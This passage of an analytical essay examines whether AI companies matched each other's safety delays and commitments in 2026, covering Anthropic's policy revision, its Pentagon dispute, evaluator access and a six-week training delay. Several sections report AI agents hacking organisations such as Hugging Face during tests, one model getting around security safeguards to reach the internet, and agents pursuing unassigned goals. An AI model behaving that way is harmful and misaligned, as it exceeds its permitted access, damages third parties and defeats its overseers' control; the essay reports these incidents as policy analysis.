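| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
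| A rival has a better measure that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| At least one close rival has weak measures | No promise to delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, which may be the most common. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released leading models within an hour of each other in February 2026, so neither had an obvious lead. The second promise would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence about every close competitor.

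Both versions were conditional, since the old policy also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund point out that they differ in where Anthropic starts. Under the old policy, it promised strict future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it promises less and will do more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. In an assurance game, two companies that follow the old rule both start with strict safeguards, and neither gives the other a reason to relax them. Two companies that follow the new rule may each wait for the other to do more first.

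Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, while a report that the risk is too high is much easier to ignore if the company releases the model anyway. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the old promise was firmer than it was.

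Williams and Freund's view became more positive on closer study. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it added regular risk reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. But it still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff without waiting for anyone else. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

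Pausing alone would not necessarily make the world less safe, even though the collective action problem is real. In Gan's three-company scenario, one company's slowdown lowered the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if the research and influence it would lose by pausing matter more than the danger it would avoid creating, and it has not shown that they do. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate, but rivals and the public cannot rely on it to pause because it has left the choice open.

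OpenAI did not immediately follow Anthropic in dropping its promise to stop. In May 2026, it described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The framework calls for a halt to development when a model reaches a "Critical" level without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI paused some of its work on the model.

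### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

The week Anthropic revised its policy, it was also in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over limits on military use of its models. Those limits were separate from the promise to pause. The department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use.

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement to drop two exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He said current AI was not reliable enough to control such weapons. The Defense Department replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said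 he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. According to OpenAI, the contract allowed all lawful uses except mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract relied on existing laws and policies, OpenAI's control over how its models ran, and the involvement of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI claimed this gave stronger protection than Anthropic's earlier contract. After critics said the wording left room for surveillance, OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI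 also asked the department to offer the same terms to other AI companies.

The department thus punished Anthropic for insisting on limits and gave business to OpenAI, which accepted different terms. OpenAI may not have been the less restrictive company, though, because it said its limits were at least as strong. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the full contract and how the military uses the models. The main difference in the public statements is that Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses even if the law allowed them, while OpenAI's contract relied more on the law.

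The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. The supply-chain designation was a greater threat, because it could drive away other customers that worked with the military. Few ordinary buyers can do that to a supplier, so the dispute is weak evidence about how companies or consumers would treat a more restrictive one. Some consumers favored Anthropic, and its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend.

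## Did AI companies match each other's delays and restrictions?

A company that matches a rival's delay may lose months of sales or research, while copying a written policy can take only a few weeks. AI companies have held models back since at least 2019, and several did so in 2026. It is often hard to tell whether a company was responding to a rival or to a problem of its own.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

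In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. It released only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Other developers disagreed about whether to withhold their models too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a similar model and decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. But in August, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger text generator in September. OpenAI's restraint could therefore delay misuse only until another developer was able to build a similar model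 and willing to publish it.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch before OpenAI, though nobody knows whether Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT.

Rivals could not follow this example, because Anthropic had not announced the model. The secrecy may even have hurried them, since a company that hears about a rival's product but not the decision to hold it back will expect a launch. The Atlantic later reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot were spreading inside OpenAI shortly before it launched ChatGPT.

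### Restricted models and pauses after accidents

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The size of the lost lead is Amodei's own estimate.

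OpenAI and Google also restricted models after Anthropic did. In September, OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access. OpenAI's restriction probably cost it sales, but OpenAI had its own reason for it, because its written policy called for safeguards on models it treated as a high cyber risk. It had already treated one of its models that way in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

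The year's pauses in training are even harder to attribute to a rival's example. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July. Meta reported a similar break-in on 5 August. Google reported three on 18 September, four months after they happened and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them.

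OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September one of OpenAI's internal models got around its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of that month.

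These pauses were costly, but OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after an accident of their own and would probably have done so regardless of the other. They may still have learned from each other's accidents. Anthropic announced the results of its review nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the admission prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic would then have been acting more like a firm that learns its product may share a rival's flaw than like one that reciprocates a rival's restraint.

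### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

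He proposed three steps in the essay: evaluators embedded in every leading company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of development, and an attempt to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed only to the first, so it did not commit to slowing its own development.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported how quickly other CEOs replied to the essay. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" after about an hour. After two and a half hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security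 concerns.

Musk and Hassabis made no specific promises. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Rivals would have little reason to match that kind of restraint.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators access close to an employee's. This looks more like a match than anything else that month, because it came within hours of Amodei's essay and Altman presented it as agreement with Amodei's idea. But he also said that pacing had been a major subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and OpenAI had already let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack. The essay probably hastened a promise that OpenAI was already considering.

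The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were unenthusiastic. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the essay as coming from a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, the exercise was a bid to write the industry's rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should develop AI.

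On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. It added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to admit evaluators. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have now made a similar promise, but they made it jointly at the White House, so it is weak evidence that they were following Anthropic.

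### Who decides what evaluators can publish

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise in an afternoon because neither company had yet settled the most burdensome terms, namely what evaluators could see and tell the public. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

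The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a competitor. The precautions they discussed included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. That ban would prevent a single evaluator from checking that both companies were keeping to a slowdown.

Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it would remove confidential information but did not want to approve whole reports. It also said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. But information that a company considers secret may be what an outsider needs to judge a danger, and existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing it without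 the company's consent.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also asked for control over findings and protection from retaliation, and more than 200 researchers signed the letter.

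METR does not have this conflict. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Companies can also influence a report without a veto, as METR's experience at OpenAI shows. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days there investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six, and received more complete records only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their conclusions but said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

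In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and published an estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Rivals and legislators previously had little independent evidence of this kind. The estimate also shows that Anthropic was speeding up while calling for a slower pace.

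At the end of November, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work. Critics said the evaluators had less access than he had promised. thezvi's newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI were doing something useful by letting evaluators in, but withheld full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

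On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was slowing down without waiting for its rivals. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but had put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it would wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help make later models more capable.

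Anthropic had already disclosed what appears to be the same delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, which said it had postponed pretraining of a new model for more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes the purpose as better protection against theft of the model and other intellectual property. In the essay, Amodei also cited the quality of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions, as a reason, and said that no incident had caused the delay.

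A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. It proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

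| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues | Paused training in September |
| Under way | A training delay until at least January and a pause in general releases of new frontier models | – |
| Promised | A 14-day wait before new models help build their successors | Regular publication of its models' perplexity |
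| Proposed for everyone | A law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, along with testing and limits on pace | Shared capability thresholds, with no figures yet |

OpenAI did not match Anthropic's delay. It had paused earlier, after an accident, and its statement includes no waiting period. Its new promise is to publish figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The figures could help rivals see how fast OpenAI is progressing. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

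Amodei called the six-week delay from Anthropic's measures "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's formula for three evenly matched companies, arriving six weeks late would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 percent. The delay is also much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic will recover some of the lost time because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

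The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back even less, because it can keep using its previous model in the meantime. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster. In 14 days, researchers using the old model do work that would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back 10 to 15 days on the same assumption. The lost time grows with the size of the improvement, and a brake matters most when the improvement is large. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would set researchers back 7 days.

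Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was about to spend the time refining the results. Tech Trenches still believes the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

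### Customers, rivals and share prices

Google did not visibly slow its model releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and that Google says it ranks first on one index of coding agents. Neon cannot be a reply to Amodei's second essay, which came 12 days later. It came out after the prospectus had disclosed Anthropic's delay, but three weeks is too short to develop a frontier model, and Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October. Its release therefore does not show that Google sped up to exploit the delay.

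Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A delay in pretraining affects sales only when the finished model comes out late, months after the missed start date. The pause in general releases could reduce sales sooner.

The delay could eventually cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, and that revenue grew 45 percent from the previous quarter. If all that growth depended on new models, and every model came out six weeks late, revenue at any given time would be about 16 percent lower than otherwise. Older models also attract customers, so this estimate is probably too high unless customers who leave for a rival never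 return. Growth had already slowed from 145 percent the quarter before, so a weak result in early 2027 would not by itself show how much the delay cost.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares, listed at $83 on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day of the essay, to close at $106.45. But index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes. The shares were already up about 8 percent in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, though traders may have bought early because they expected the funds to buy. The prospectus had also disclosed the training delay five weeks earlier, so the rise shows at most that investors were not alarmed by the other measures.

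### Why did they slow down?

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can lead others to become more careful, a process he calls a "race to the top". He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This is a plausible way for a first mover to put pressure on rivals without a law. But he gives no example that outsiders could check, and thezvi notes that candidates who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire its practices. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

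Others explain the slowdowns of 2026 differently. The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations for early 2027:

| Explanation | What to expect in early 2027 |
|---|---|
| Sincere restraint | Anthropic extends the delay if its safety work falls short, even if Google is ahead |
| Response to accidents | Companies pause after their own accidents and restart once they have fixed the cause |
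| Protection of large companies | They lobby for rules that small rivals cannot afford and for weaker state laws |
| Saving money | They spend less on computing, and the delayed training run is smaller than planned |

The delay so far is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company can be sincere and still refuse to slow down by more than its lead. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if Anthropic thinks things will go well 80 percent of the time when it develops AI quickly, and 60 percent of the time when a competitor does, it should not stop alone. A company that cared only about its reputation could also delay for six weeks. The two kinds of company would behave differently if Anthropic's safety work were unfinished in January and it would lose its position by delaying further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will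 admit evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does.

Accidents explain the pauses between July and September better than anything else. They explain the November delay less well, if Amodei is right that no incident caused it. But Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had reached external computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. It blamed a testing partner for leaving the internet connection on. A series of such failures can lead a company to tighten its security even if no single failure is the cause.

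EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up. UA.News adds that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was leaked, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In the November essay, however, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should still be liable for harm even if they follow the rules. If Anthropic backs a bill in 2027 that overrides state laws, the suspicion will look more justified.

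The argument about money is the weakest. EconoTimes suggests that a pause would let companies recover their costs, but Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, and postponing a training run saves it little. It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay for whether or not it uses them, although it could use the chips to serve customers instead. EconoTimes also suggests that a pause might hide a plateau in progress, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed counts against this.

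These explanations don't settle whether rivals will copy Anthropic. In early 2027, any company that uses its own models for research could simply adopt a 14-day wait, without a law or an agreement. It would lose only a few days of progress per model, so lost progress would be a poor excuse if OpenAI and Google still decline.
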